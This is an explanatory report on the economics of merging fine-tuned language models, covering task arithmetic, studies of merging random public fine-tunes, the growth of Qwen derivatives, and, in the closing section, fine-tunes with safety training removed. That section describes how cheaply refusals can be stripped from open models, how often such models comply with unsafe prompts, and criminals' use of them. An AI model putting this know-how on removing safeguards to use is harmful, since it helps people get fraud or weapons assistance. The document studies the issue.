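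If the new base model was pretrained from scratch, simply adding the old fine-tune's weight changes to it gives roughly no gain. Makers who have kept their data can repeat the training for $10 each, or $1,000 for the whole pool, but they need a reason to do so. If only 20 of them do, an outsider who wants the other 80 skills has to reassemble the data and repeat the training, at $5,010 per skill or about $400,000 in total. With some examples of each task, the outsider could try to recover part of the gain by aligning the old weight changes with the new model, perhaps a third to a half if the results for image models carry over.

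Expiry therefore hurts people who merge models far more than it hurts the donors' makers. The problem is worst with donors such as WizardMath, whose makers never released the training data. If makers published the data along with the model, others could rebuild the donor on any later base for the price of the GPU time.

A donor's effect can also fade over a series of small updates. If each update preserves 80% of the effect and the losses multiply, about half is left after three updates (0.8³ = 0.51). With an update every six months, the effect would halve in about a year and a half. Neither the 80% figure nor the assumption that losses multiply is well tested, and the OLMo results suggest that one short but intensive phase of training can do more damage than several gentle ones. For a family with frequent releases, such as Qwen, the number of new versions matters less than whether each continues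 from the last one's weights.

People can keep merging on the old base, where all the donors still work. They miss the new base's improvements, but these may be very small at first. On Cao and colleagues' tests, the unchanged Llama 3 Instruct 70B did no worse than a model made by moving its post-training to Llama 3.1.

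## Twelve public fine-tunes merged at random: what an average donor is worth

People chose the donors in the cases so far, so the results are a poor guide to how useful a typical fine-tune on Hugging Face is to somebody else.

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata come closer to measuring this in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. For each of four base models, they picked 12 public fine-tunes, merged random selections, and checked whether the merged model beat the base.

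### The experiment

The base models were Qwen3 4B and 8B and the Instruct versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their fine-tunes include Italian and Japanese models, several for finance, one for formal mathematical proofs, one for controlling household devices and one that evaluates investment offers from the television programme *Shark Tank*. Each set of 12 has at least one model whose maker had removed its refusals.

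For each base, the researchers drew 15 random selections each of two, four, six, eight and ten donors, and also merged all 12. They used the same selections for every method, for a total of 304 merges per method across the four bases. They tested each merge on 16 benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions on science, medicine, common sense and general knowledge. The benchmarks include five of the six tests from the first Open LLM Leaderboard.

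Task arithmetic did best overall. The table shows its average results over the four bases, with gains in percentage points. The first column shows the fine-tunes before merging.

| Number of donors | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share that beat the base (%) | 25 | 49 | 88 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average gain over the base | −1.11 | −0.02 | +0.50 | +0.74 | +0.87 | +0.93 | +1.02 |
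| 1.21 − 2.32/n | −1.11 | +0.05 | +0.63 | +0.82 | +0.92 | +0.98 | +1.02 |

Only 12 of the 48 fine-tunes beat their own base, and the average one scored about a point lower. Merging two of them beat the base about half the time. All 184 merges of six or more donors beat the base, but this is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because the merges share many donors. For example, any two selections of ten donors out of 12 have at least eight in common. The gains were also small, between 0.7 and 1.6 points with all 12 donors, depending on the base.

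### Why many mediocre donors beat one

Task arithmetic usually adds the task vectors. In this experiment, MergeKit divided the sum by the number of donors, so with a coefficient of 1 each merge was the average of its donors. Without this division, accuracy fell quickly as the coefficient rose.

Most of the task vectors pointed in nearly unrelated directions, although a few pairs of Llama 3.1 8B donors were quite similar. If *n* vectors of equal length point in unrelated directions, their average is 1/√*n* as long as each one. A merge of 12 donors is therefore less than a third as far from the base model as a typical donor.

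That can be enough to turn a loss into a gain. Suppose that moving a fraction *s* of the way from the base to a donor changes the average score by

a × s − b × s²,

so that a small step helps and a large one does harm. A single fine-tune is a full step, which changes the score by a − b. The average of *n* donors takes a step of 1/*n* towards each of them. If their effects simply add up, the total change is

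n × (a/n − b/n²) = a − b/n.

The bottom row of the table uses this formula, with a and b chosen to match the first and last columns. Its results are within 0.15 points of the five values in between. This doesn't prove the explanation, but it suggests that the average fine-tune contains a small general improvement, which the full amount of training more than cancels out. It also suggests that the gain on these tests levels off at about 1.2 points, and that going from 12 random donors to 24 would add only 0.1.

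Testing the fine-tunes and keeping the best one can work better than merging them. For Llama 3.1 8B, Hitit and colleagues compared merges with a strong fine-tune that scored 59.0, against 56.9 for the base model. None of the 61 task-arithmetic merges of four or more donors beat that fine-tune. The merge of all 12 scored 0.6 points below it, so someone who tested none of the donors would still get about three-quarters of its improvement over the base.

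The study reports that merges beat the best fine-tune for each of the other three bases, but this claim is unreliable. The Qwen3 4B reference model, which was treated as the best fine-tune, scored below the base and below nine of the 12 fine-tunes, so it can't have been the best. Two of the Llama 3.1 8B fine-tunes also scored above their reference, but that only strengthens the result for that base.

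### Why the newer methods did worse

| Average gain over the base (points) | 2 donors | 12 donors |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +1.02 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | +1.07 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | +0.06 | +0.36 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −5.36 |

TSV-Merge, Iso-C and Subspace Boosting are *subspace methods*. Fine-tuning changes each table of weights in a model, and these methods use singular value decomposition to split such changes into simple patterns of different strengths. TSV-Merge keeps the strongest patterns from each donor, adjusts them so that different donors' patterns don't overlap, and adds them up. Iso-C combines all the donors' changes first and then gives every pattern the same strength. Subspace Boosting is applied on top of another merging method and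 strengthens only the weaker patterns.

This makes sense when each donor has learned one clear task, because the strong patterns then probably carry the skill, and equalising them stops one donor's changes from overwhelming the others. Random donors are not separated by task this clearly. Plain averaging shrinks their conflicting changes, whereas TSV-Merge and Iso-C keep them large. The averaged models generally stayed within a distance of 50 from the base. TSV-Merge and Iso-C typically moved the smaller models by 100 to 300 and the 8B models by more than 300, which Hitit and colleagues think moved them out of the base's basin.

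TIES has a milder form of the same problem, because it discards many of the changes that would have helped to cancel the others. The researchers avoided damage by using a coefficient of only 0.1, which left little effect of any kind. Model Stock errs in the other direction. It goes only part of the way from the base to the donors' average, by a fraction

t = n × cos θ / (1 + (n − 1) × cos θ),

where θ is the typical angle between two task vectors. With 12 donors and a cosine of 0.01, a plausible value here, t is 0.11, so the merge hardly leaves the base.

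The comparison may be somewhat unfair to TSV-Merge and Iso-C. Both ran with a coefficient of 1, and the published tests of other coefficients cover task arithmetic and TIES but not these two. A smaller coefficient might have prevented much of the damage.

### What general tests leave out

A fine-tune that scores a point below its base on these benchmarks may still be good at what it was trained to do. Someone who wants a model to control household devices won't mind if it gets slightly worse at medical exams. None of the 16 benchmarks tests household control, Japanese or formal proofs, so the experiment can't show whether a merge inherited those skills. A merge of 12 fine-tunes contains only a twelfth of each task vector, so it probably inherited little of most of those skills.

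Five of the 12 fine-tunes in the Llama 3.2 3B set come from MergeBench, a collection of specialist models that researchers trained for merging experiments. Only two of the 12 beat the base model, so at least three of the MergeBench specialists count as no better than the base.

The researchers picked the 12 fine-tunes themselves to cover a range of subjects, and several came from established laboratories. Only the selections from those 12 were random. Donors drawn at random from Hugging Face would probably do worse.

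In a smaller experiment, Hitit and colleagues chose three mathematical and three medical fine-tunes of each Qwen3 model. Averaging all six gave nearly the same scores on mathematics as averaging the three mathematical ones, and likewise for medicine. They conclude that donors with distinct roles barely interfere with each other. However, the scores would also be similar if none of these averages had moved far from the base model.

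### Merging donors made for the purpose

He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) considered using models from Hugging Face in *MergeBench* but decided against it because the quality was too uneven to check automatically and many models were fine-tuned from older base models. Good multilingual models were also scarce, although good ones for mathematics and programming were easy to find. Some models, such as CodeLlama and Llama 2 Chat, couldn't be merged despite having a common ancestor.

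They trained 40 specialists instead, one per skill on each of eight base models with 2 to 9 billion weights. The five skills were following instructions, mathematics, programming, other languages and refusing harmful requests. With the best methods, merges on the small pretrained bases kept about 80% of the specialists' performance, while merges on the instruction-tuned bases and on the 8B and 9B pretrained bases kept over 90%.

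These percentages include whatever the base model could already do. If the base scores 50, a specialist 70 and the merge 63, the merge keeps 90% of the specialist's performance but only 65% of its improvement over the base. The results still show that merging well-chosen donors can transfer specialised skills, which random merging of public fine-tunes has not been shown to do.

In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) merged models with up to 64 billion weights. They trained 64 specialists from Google's PaLM 2, covering eight kinds of language task such as summarising and answering questions, and ran 384 merges. Merging worked much better when the base model was instruction-tuned. Among 8B models without instruction tuning, merges of two donors kept 66% of the donors' performance and merges of eight kept 39%. With instruction tuning, the figures were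 91% and 86%. Larger models also merged better.

Adding donors kept improving the larger instruction-tuned merges on tasks that none of the donors had trained for. With more than six donors, these merges beat a model trained on all eight kinds of task at once. The small general gains from random public fine-tunes may be a weaker form of this effect, since their base models were also instruction-tuned.

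But somebody has to pay for good specialists, and He and colleagues note that training several of them costs about as much as training one model on all the tasks, and that the single model usually does better on those tasks. Merging therefore saves money mainly for people who find suitable specialists already published. He and colleagues released all 40 of theirs. Google has not released the weights of PaLM 2, so the public can't use the 64 specialists.

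### Longer training can make a worse donor

A donor can also be good at its own task and still merge badly. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, fine-tuned a CLIP image model on eight tasks and the language model T5-Base on seven. They stopped training after different numbers of steps and merged the resulting models. The table gives average accuracies in per cent, with task arithmetic as the merging method.

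| | 256 steps | 2,048 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Image donors, each on its own task | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| Merge of the image donors | 72.7 | 69.8 |
| Language donors, each on its own task | 78.2 | 81.9 |
| Merge of the language donors | 73.7 | 70.1 |

Training the donors eight times as much improved them but made the merges worse. The effect was stronger for adapters. When the team merged image adapters with TIES, accuracy fell from 66.9% with adapters trained for 128 steps to 50.7% with adapters trained for 2,048.

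Horoi and colleagues blame memorisation. Models learn the typical examples early, and after the first 100 steps the hardest tenth of the images accounts for more than half of the remaining loss. To measure memorisation, the team trained 40 models on each image dataset, leaving out a different handful of examples each time. For each example, they compared the confidence of the models that had trained on it with that of the models that hadn't. The difference grew from 0.21 at 256 steps to 0.45 at 2,048 for the hardest examples, but never exceeded 0.01 for the easiest.

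Memorising odd examples changes the weights in ways that don't help with other tasks and that interfere with other donors. Merging destroys much of what the model memorised. More than half of the training examples that merged models forgot were among the hardest 30%. Removing hard examples from the training data made the merges worse, however, so some of what the models learn from them is useful. Stopping early worked better. The T5 merges reached 74% to 75% when the team stopped training once the validation score levelled off, which took 269 or 485 steps on average, depending on the stopping rule.

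A donor therefore does not necessarily become more valuable to other people when its maker spends more on training it. The maker wants the best model for one task and has no reason to stop training at the point where the model is most useful for other people's merges. Horoi and colleagues suggest also publishing an intermediate checkpoint, which would take the maker very little extra effort.

It is unclear how far this applies to the language models people merge today. The experiments used models with at most 3 billion weights and varied only the length of training. A developer who spends more on better data may well produce a better donor. Sakana AI's Japanese donor merged well despite its long extra pretraining. Long training also did little harm when fully fine-tuned models were merged by plain averaging, though that method gave worse merges overall.

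### How many fine-tunes are useful donors

Most people who publish fine-tunes don't intend them for merging. Choshen, Venezian and colleagues wrote in *Fusing finetuned models for better pretraining* (2022) that people shared fine-tunes mainly so that others could reproduce their results or use the model for its original task. Hugging Face had 27,000 models then and now has more than two million, which makes good donors harder to pick out.

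Download counts are a poor guide to which donors are good. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found only a very weak correlation between a model's popularity and its performance. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (2026) tested over 2,000 fine-tunes and compared only those with a common ancestor. Every family contained little-known models that beat the popular choice, including some that were better all round. Part of their lead may be luck, but some good donors evidently get few downloads.

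Finding them takes time more than money if the skill can be tested automatically. Scoring 1,000 fine-tunes with 8 billion weights on 200 questions each, at 1,000 tokens per question, takes about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, two-thirds as many as the small fine-tune described at the beginning. Downloading them at 100 megabits a second would take 15 days.

There are therefore far fewer useful donors than public fine-tunes. Many fine-tunes are worse than their base model in general ability, and only a few are relevant to any particular skill. Even for the widely used Llama 2 13B, Akiba and colleagues found only two that suited their Japanese mathematics merge.

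## Qwen: how derivatives accumulate around a popular base model

If few public fine-tunes are worth merging, someone who needs a particular skill is most likely to find it in a model derived from a base that many people have fine-tuned. Among language models, the obvious base to look at is Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models in different sizes and versions, and others have published well over 100,000 models made from them.

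### Three counts in one year

A *derivative* is any published fine-tune, adapter, quantised copy or merge that names another model as its source. In a March 2026 report, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen. Its summer report, which Constellation Research quotes, counted 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing every day during the first seven months of the year. By the end of November there were more than 170,000, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese news article on the autumn report.

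The total has grown at a roughly constant rate in 2026. The increase between the first two reports looks faster than 210 a day, probably because the March figure was already a few months old. Subtracting seven months of growth at the stated pace from the summer count gives 107,000 to 113,000 at the start of January. The increase from summer to autumn also fits about 200 a day, as far as the rounded figure allows.

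Hugging Face as a whole grew from 2.43 to 2.96 million public models in the same seven months, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese summary of the summer report. That is about 2,500 new models a day, so about 8% of new models were Qwen derivatives. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives at the time, and Meta's had about 58,000.

In August, Alibaba told reporters that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives (Fortune, 2026), twice Hugging Face's count from the same week. Most of the gap probably comes from two differences in what the two companies count.

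- Hugging Face's lower figure covers models that name a Qwen model as their source. Its March report also mentions a wider count, of every model with a Qwen tag, which came to more than 200,000. If the ratio between the two counts stayed the same, the wider one would have reached about 270,000 by the summer.
- TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* points out that Alibaba has its own site for sharing models, ModelScope. Hugging Face doesn't count models that people publish only there.

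The lower count leaves out fine-tunes whose makers didn't name their source, and the higher one probably includes models that have little to do with Qwen's weights. Both include models that aren't useful as donors for merging.

### How many of the derivatives are donors

Adapters add skill to the donor pool, while quantised copies add none and merges contain only the training their donors already had. The most common kind of adapter, LoRA, stores the change to a table of weights as the product of two thin tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, a LoRA adapter of rank 16 stores one table of 4,096 by 16 and another of 16 by 4,096, which together hold 1/128 as many numbers. Multiplying them gives that table's part of the task vector, so an adapter is as good for merging as a full fine-tune with the same changes.

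Hugging Face's totals lump all of these together, but the family tree of a smaller model gives some idea of the proportions. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the links between 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and describes the 146 derivatives of one of IBM's Granite 3.1 models. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, five as fine-tunes and 13 as quantised copies. Only two of the fine-tunes had derivatives of their own, but these continued for several more generations.

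If the same proportion held for Qwen, about 42,000 of the 151,448 derivatives would be fine-tunes. But one small family is weak evidence, and another source allows a higher number. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* describes a Stanford analysis that counted only fine-tunes. Uploads peaked at nearly 6,000 a month in April 2025, and in September 63% of new fine-tunes used Chinese base models. Together, these figures imply at most 3,800 fine-tunes a month, or about 125 a day, across all Chinese models. If the upload rate was no higher in 2026, fine-tunes make up at most about two-thirds of Qwen's 180 to 210 new derivatives a day.

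A reasonable guess is therefore between 40,000 and 100,000 fine-tunes and adapters. Their share may be falling, because quantised copies are multiplying much faster than other models. GGUF, the file format most people use to run models at home, usually holds quantised weights. In the first seven months of 2026, the number of repositories declaring the GGUF library grew by 464%, according to 华尔街见闻, while the number of all models grew by 21.5%.

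Some of the most popular derivatives are quantised versions of fine-tuned models. Hugging Face's *Models* page lists 1.73 million downloads for a modified Qwen3.8-27B in GGUF format by the user DavidAU, compared with 7.52 million for Alibaba's original. Anyone merging such a model needs the unrounded weights or has to accept some loss of precision.

The count of Qwen's derivatives can also be too low. Unsloth, the third-largest source of derivatives on Hugging Face, after Qwen and Google, is an account that republishes other developers' models in quantised form and in versions ready for fine-tuning. Many of its models are copies of Qwen. A fine-tune of one of these copies also descends from Qwen, but it may be missing from Qwen's total if its maker names only Unsloth as the source.

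### Many pools under one name

Even 100,000 Qwen fine-tunes would not form a single pool for merging. Nobody can average a 4-billion-weight model with an 8-billion-weight one, and models of the same size from different generations may have been pretrained separately. The useful count for someone merging models is therefore the number of fine-tunes that share the same starting point, or a close enough one.

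The 460 released models have 151,448 derivatives, an average of about 330 each. If the guesses above are right, between 90 and 220 of those would be fine-tunes or adapters. The real distribution must be very uneven, since a few sizes are popular and Alibaba's releases probably include quantised copies of its own models, which few people would fine-tune. The number of fine-tunes may well range from none for an obscure size to thousands for a popular one.

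Models also don't need exactly the same starting point to be merged. There was no loss barrier between the base and post-trained versions of two Qwen2.5 models, so fine-tunes of one version can probably be merged with fine-tunes of the other. Fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-Coder or Qwen2.5-Math probably can't be merged with them, because the extra pretraining moved those models too far from the base model.

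### How a family grows after a release

Laufer and colleagues plotted the growth of the ten largest families in their data and found S-shaped curves. Few derivatives appear at first, then many, and then the flow dries up. The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic function,

derivatives after t weeks = K / (1 + exp(−r × (t − t₀))),

where K is the final number, t₀ is the week when half of them have appeared, and r sets how steep the curve is. The table shows an invented example with K = 1,000, t₀ = 8 and r = 0.5. To keep it simple, all the derivatives are donors in one pool.

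| Weeks after release | Donors | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 153 |
| 4 | 119 | 7,021 |
| 8 | 500 | 124,750 |
| 12 | 881 | 387,640 |
| 16 | 982 | 481,671 |

New donors appear fastest in week 8, at about 18 a day. Pairs accumulate later than donors, so when half the donors have appeared, only a quarter of the eventual pairs exist. Mistral 7B followed a similar order in 2023. The first well-known fine-tunes came out within weeks of the base model, but merging took off only after about three months.

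Real curves may be slower or faster than this one. Hugging Face's March report puts the average period of engagement with an open model at about six weeks, with the peak almost immediately after release. Derivatives of a popular model could still start slowly, because that average covers all kinds of models and the ten largest families are exceptional. People can also like or discuss a model on the day it comes out, whereas a fine-tune takes time to make. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026. According to 凤凰网科技, it got more than 13,000 likes in its first month and only about 6,000 in the next two, but its derivatives probably peaked later.

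Qwen keeps gaining a steady 200 derivatives a day, even though growth levels off for single families, because Alibaba keeps releasing models. As interest in one release fades, people start fine-tuning the next, and the overlapping S-curves add up to a roughly straight line. But the total overstates how many derivatives anyone can merge, since many were built on older releases and their fine-tuning may not carry over to the newest base.

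A new base model can come out before the previous one's pool of derivatives has filled. Qwen's *Collections* page shows that Alibaba had begun publishing open Qwen4 models by early December 2026, including one with 35 billion weights, less than four months after Qwen3.8-27B. In the invented example, the pool would have been nearly full by then. With a curve half as steep and a midpoint twice as late, it would have been only half full, and so would have contained only a quarter of its eventual pairs. Older bases keep some users after a new release. The Models page, for example, also lists a recently updated fine-tune of Qwen3.5-4B for 3D modelling code.

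### More combinations than anyone can test

A pool of n donors allows n × (n − 1) / 2 pairs, so 1,000 donors allow 499,500. If the same donors are split into ten separate pools of 100, each pool allows 4,950 pairs, and the total falls by 90% to 49,500. For merges of three donors, the same split reduces the number of possible combinations by 99%, from 166 million to 1.6 million.

This is the main reason it matters that so many people fine-tune the same model. The next fine-tune published in the large pool creates 1,000 new pairs, while the same work in one of the small pools creates 100, whether or not the fine-tune's maker knows or cares.

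Most of the pairs will be useless. Merging two random fine-tunes beat the base model only about half the time, and then not by much. Someone therefore has to test them, which soon becomes the expensive part. With the assumptions used earlier, an H100 needs about eight seconds to score a merge of 8 billion weights on 200 questions:

| | Merges to test | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
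| All pairs, ten pools of 100 | 49,500 | 110 | $330 |
| All pairs, one pool of 1,000 | 499,500 | 1,110 | $3,300 |
| All triples, one pool of 1,000 | 166 million | 369,000 | $1.1 million |

These costs are underestimates, because they cover only one choice of coefficients per merge and leave out the time for making and loading each model. If that takes three minutes per model, as it may on ordinary equipment, one machine would need nearly three years for the half-million pairs.

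A bigger problem is that a larger pool needs longer tests as well as more of them, because short tests are not accurate enough to compare so many candidates. A model that gets half of 200 questions right has a standard error of 3.5 points. If the errors were independent, the luckiest of 499,500 equally good merges would score about 4.7 standard errors, or nearly 17 points, above its true level. The actual exaggeration is smaller, as it was on the Open LLM Leaderboard, but a search on this scale could easily pick a lucky merge over a better one. Using 5,000 questions would reduce the 17-point exaggeration to about 3 points, but it would raise the cost of testing all pairs to about $83,000.

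The economist Martin Weitzman described a similar imbalance in *Recombinant Growth* (1998), a paper about where new ideas come from. He compared inventors to plant breeders, who make new varieties by crossing existing ones. Each successful cross can be used in further crosses, so the number of possible combinations eventually grows faster than the economy. From then on, there are always more combinations than people have time to work through, so growth depends on how much effort they can put into doing so.

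Suppose that one pair of models in a thousand yields a useful new model when merged. Testing all pairs of 1,000 donors would give about 500 new models. Pairing these with each other and with the original donors would give another 600 or so, and each later round would give more. But if people can test only 10,000 pairs a month, they find ten useful models a month, however large the pool gets.

Merging probably lacks the full feedback in Weitzman's model, however. If somebody merges donors A and B in equal parts and then merges the result with donor C, the outcome is

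base + ¼ × (task vector A) + ¼ × (task vector B) + ½ × (task vector C).

Anyone could have made this model directly from A, B and C. With plain task arithmetic, merging models that are already merges only changes the coefficients on the same task vectors. This can help people find good coefficients, but it can't add anything the original donors lacked. New task vectors come from training, which may be why the successful Mistral lineage alternated between merging and DPO.

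People also search selectively. Testing 1,000 donors individually takes a little over two hours on an H100. Keeping the 20 best at the desired skill leaves only 190 pairs, which take less than half an hour to test. This shortcut misses donors that do badly alone but combine well, and it needs an automatic test of the skill. For most published models, there aren't even informal user reports to go by. 华尔街见闻 reports that 85.6% of models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads.

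AI agents may be making it possible to test more models. In September 2026, software that identified itself as an agent created about one in seven of the new repositories on Hugging Face, according to 凤凰网科技. Agents can already search for models and run jobs there, which is most of what a merging search requires. They would save people's time but still need the same GPUs and tests.

### A 2026 model made by stacking

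A single derivative can draw on many people's spending. For a model published in 2026, Kyle Hessling started with two fine-tunes of Qwen by a user called Jackrong. One imitates the outputs of Claude, Anthropic's closed model, and the other imitates those of GLM, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Hessling stacked layers from the two fine-tunes instead of averaging their weights. Sakana AI's researchers had chained layers from different donors in a similar way. Stacking keeps each layer's weights intact, but it makes the model deeper, so every token takes more computation than in either donor. Where the two sets of layers meet, a layer that was trained on signals from the layer below it in its own model now receives signals from a different position in the other model. Because both donors descend from Qwen, these signals are similar enough to those it was trained on to make the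 stack a sensible starting point, but they still differ.

Unlike an averaged model, the stacked model needed further training, so Hessling had to supply data and GPU time and check whether the training had worked. This was probably a small part of the total cost of the model's abilities. Alibaba had paid for the pretraining, Jackrong for the two fine-tunes, and Anthropic and Z.ai for training the models that those fine-tunes imitate. Anthropic has never published Claude's weights, so nobody outside the company can use Claude itself as a donor, but some of its style and reasoning can still enter Qwen derivatives through text it has written. How much of Claude's ability carries over is uncertain, because a small model can copy a better model's style without being able to solve the same problems.

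### Who pays for the supply, and why they publish

Alibaba pays for training the base models, the largest single cost, and lets people use most of the open ones commercially for free. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes this as a strategy of turning Qwen into infrastructure that others build on. Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google* explains how the strategy can reinforce itself, as developers who adopt Qwen publish their own versions, which attract more users. Some of the people who build on Qwen also become customers of Alibaba's cloud computing business, which sells to companies in regions including Southeast Asia and Africa.

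Merging suits this strategy because every merge of Qwen fine-tunes is another Qwen model, and Alibaba benefits from its popularity without training anything. The people who made the fine-tunes may not benefit. Merges on the Open LLM Leaderboard drew a complaint from ajibawa-2023 because they outranked the fine-tunes they were made from.

Chip companies, by contrast, publish models to sell hardware. Nvidia and AMD each put more than 200 new models on Hugging Face in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other company, according to 华尔街见闻. Many of these are existing models adapted to run well on the companies' own chips, so they advertise the hardware. Such conversions mostly add nothing to the donor pool. Both companies would sell more chips if more people ran open models, so they are unlikely to lose interest in the supply of these models.

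Other firms fine-tune open models for their own products, and some publish the results to attract customers or staff. Publishing a finished model has little downside for them unless it helps a competitor or the model contains confidential data. Those risks give companies good reason to keep their best fine-tunes private, so the public ones may not be representative of what firms can make.

Academics need models that other researchers can examine and retrain. 凤凰网科技 reports that at the latest editions of three large machine-learning conferences, three times as many papers used only open models as used only closed ones. The number of new scientific models on Hugging Face rose from about 6,200 between January and late November 2025 to 14,800 in the same period of 2026. Many of these are not language models, but they show that researchers publish many models without being paid for each download.

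Models made by people without a company or university behind them rose from 17% of downloads before 2022 to 39% in 2025, according to Hugging Face, partly because individuals and small groups make the quantised copies that ordinary users can run. For a hobbyist, the reward may be practice, attention or the use of the model itself. A small reward is enough to justify a fine-tune that costs ten dollars in GPU time, but assembling good data takes far longer, which may be one reason why so many public fine-tunes are mediocre.

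Hugging Face stores these derivatives and lets anyone download them. At two bytes per weight, 50,000 full fine-tunes with 8 billion weights each would take up 800 terabytes.

### What could make them stop

Losing any one fine-tuner hardly matters because so many people contribute, but all the donors in a pool depend on the base model. If Alibaba stopped releasing open models, people could keep using the existing ones, and licences that allow republication would let others keep copies online. However, if new derivatives keep following S-curves, fewer and fewer would appear over some months as interest faded.

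Alibaba has already become more selective about which models it releases openly. In November 2026 it released its most capable model, Qwen4-Max, only as a paid service, but promised smaller open models, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*. It released those in early December. Keeping Qwen4-Max closed makes little difference to most people who merge models, since it has 2.4 trillion weights and hardly any of them could have run it. Alibaba's selectivity would matter more if the company came to see its open models as competition for its paid service. TNW reports that Alibaba wants to charge the heaviest users of its open models.

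Qwen4 may interrupt the accumulation of donor models even though it is partly open. Alibaba says it changed the attention mechanism, the embeddings and the connections that carry signals past each layer. If the smaller models share these changes, task vectors from earlier Qwen models may not fit them, and a new pool would have to be built from nothing. A developer can therefore end a pool's usefulness by improving its model, even if all the old files remain available.

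Governments could also reduce the supply of new base models. China has considered limiting foreign access to its best models, and TNW calls this a bigger threat to Qwen than its competitors. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says Washington "debated a ban and declined it" over the summer. A ban on new releases would have little effect on weights people have already downloaded, but it would stop the next base model from attracting donors, at least in public, and leave people merging on an ageing one.

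If Qwen did close, fine-tuners would probably move to another family. Meta and Nvidia both released open models with about 30 billion weights in August 2026, and Meta's had 1.25 million downloads by the end of November. Fine-tuners would keep their data and experience but have to train their models again. If they split among several new bases, there could be as many fine-tunes as before but far fewer that could be merged with each other.

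## Fine-tunes with safety training removed: what merging changes for an attacker

After pretraining, developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with things like fraud or weapons. Anyone who has a model's weights can undo this training. Thousands of the derivatives on Hugging Face are attempts to do this, usually with "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names. A person with harmful aims, or *attacker*, can download these models as easily as anyone else and merge them with other fine-tunes.

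Merging probably helps attackers less than one might expect, because removing refusals is already easy. It could help them more if someone published a fine-tune with a rare and dangerous skill. People with no harmful aims may also merge an unsafe donor model without noticing.

### The public supply

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for language models whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that somebody had weakened their safety training. By 9 September 2025 there were 8,608 such repositories from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million recorded downloads.

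The number of distinct models is much smaller than the number of repositories. At least 4,609 of the repositories contain GGUF files, which are mostly quantised copies, and a single account hosts 1,593 repositories. The search terms also included "roleplay" and "unlock", so the count probably includes some models that still refuse harmful requests, but it misses models without an identifying label. The download figure includes repeat downloads by the same people, and it is only slightly higher than the 38.4 million downloads of one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

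The top five accounts supply 60.6% of the downloads, and the top 20 supply 85.8%. Most of them seem to be individuals or small teams, including mlabonne, who made the Beagle merges.

Someone looking for donors cares more about which base models these derivatives come from. About half of the repositories (4,386) belong to Meta's Llama family. Qwen's share rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards. The most common size, with about 1,750 repositories, is 8.1 billion weights, close to the size of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. An attacker can therefore usually find a donor without refusals for a popular base model.

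Models with their safety training removed were still easy to get in 2026. In May, the American public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that people could download them, and the tools for making them, from Hugging Face and GitHub. Members of the House of Representatives had watched a demonstration of such models in late April.

Nobody knows much about how people use models with their safety training removed, because the models run on users' own computers, where developers can't monitor them. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* gives a few anecdotes. Several X users said they had used the models to generate pornography, and someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used one to research a bombing. The story also notes that models without guardrails can be useful.

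### Willingness is not ability

Sokhansanj tested whether the modified models refuse less by giving 50 unsafe prompts to 20 of them and to five unmodified models. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. One unmodified model, from DeepSeek, complied with 39%, and the other four each complied with at most 18%. GPT-5 classified the answers, and it agreed with Sokhansanj's own judgement about compliance in 99.7% of a sample of 300, so marking errors can't explain the gap.

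Size made no clear difference to how often the modified models complied. Some with 14 billion weights complied as often as ones with 70 billion. But this test measures only whether a model answers, and the instructions it gives can still be faulty. The prompts also varied a good deal in seriousness, from fraud and physical harm to biased text, misinformation and subjects that Chinese law restricts.

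Removing a model's refusals gives a user access only to what the model could already do. *Malla* (2024), a study of criminal services built on language models, compared two downloadable uncensored models with two older OpenAI models that also lacked filters. OpenAI's models were better at writing malicious code and phishing emails. Today's downloadable models are much more capable than the two in that comparison, but an attacker still has to find one that complies with harmful requests and is capable enough to fulfill them.

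The study also shows that criminal sellers often took a finished uncensored model, which they could download from Hugging Face, and wrapped it in their own service. They didn't need to know how to train or merge models.

### Four routes to a harmful model

An attacker who wants a particular harmful model can download a finished one, merge donor models, fine-tune an existing model, or train one from scratch.

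Fine-tuning a model only to remove its refusals costs little. Sokhansanj cites a team that removed most of the safety training from a model with 70 billion weights for less than $200, using technology available in 2024. Another team needed only 100 examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card to make Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe prompt it had refused.

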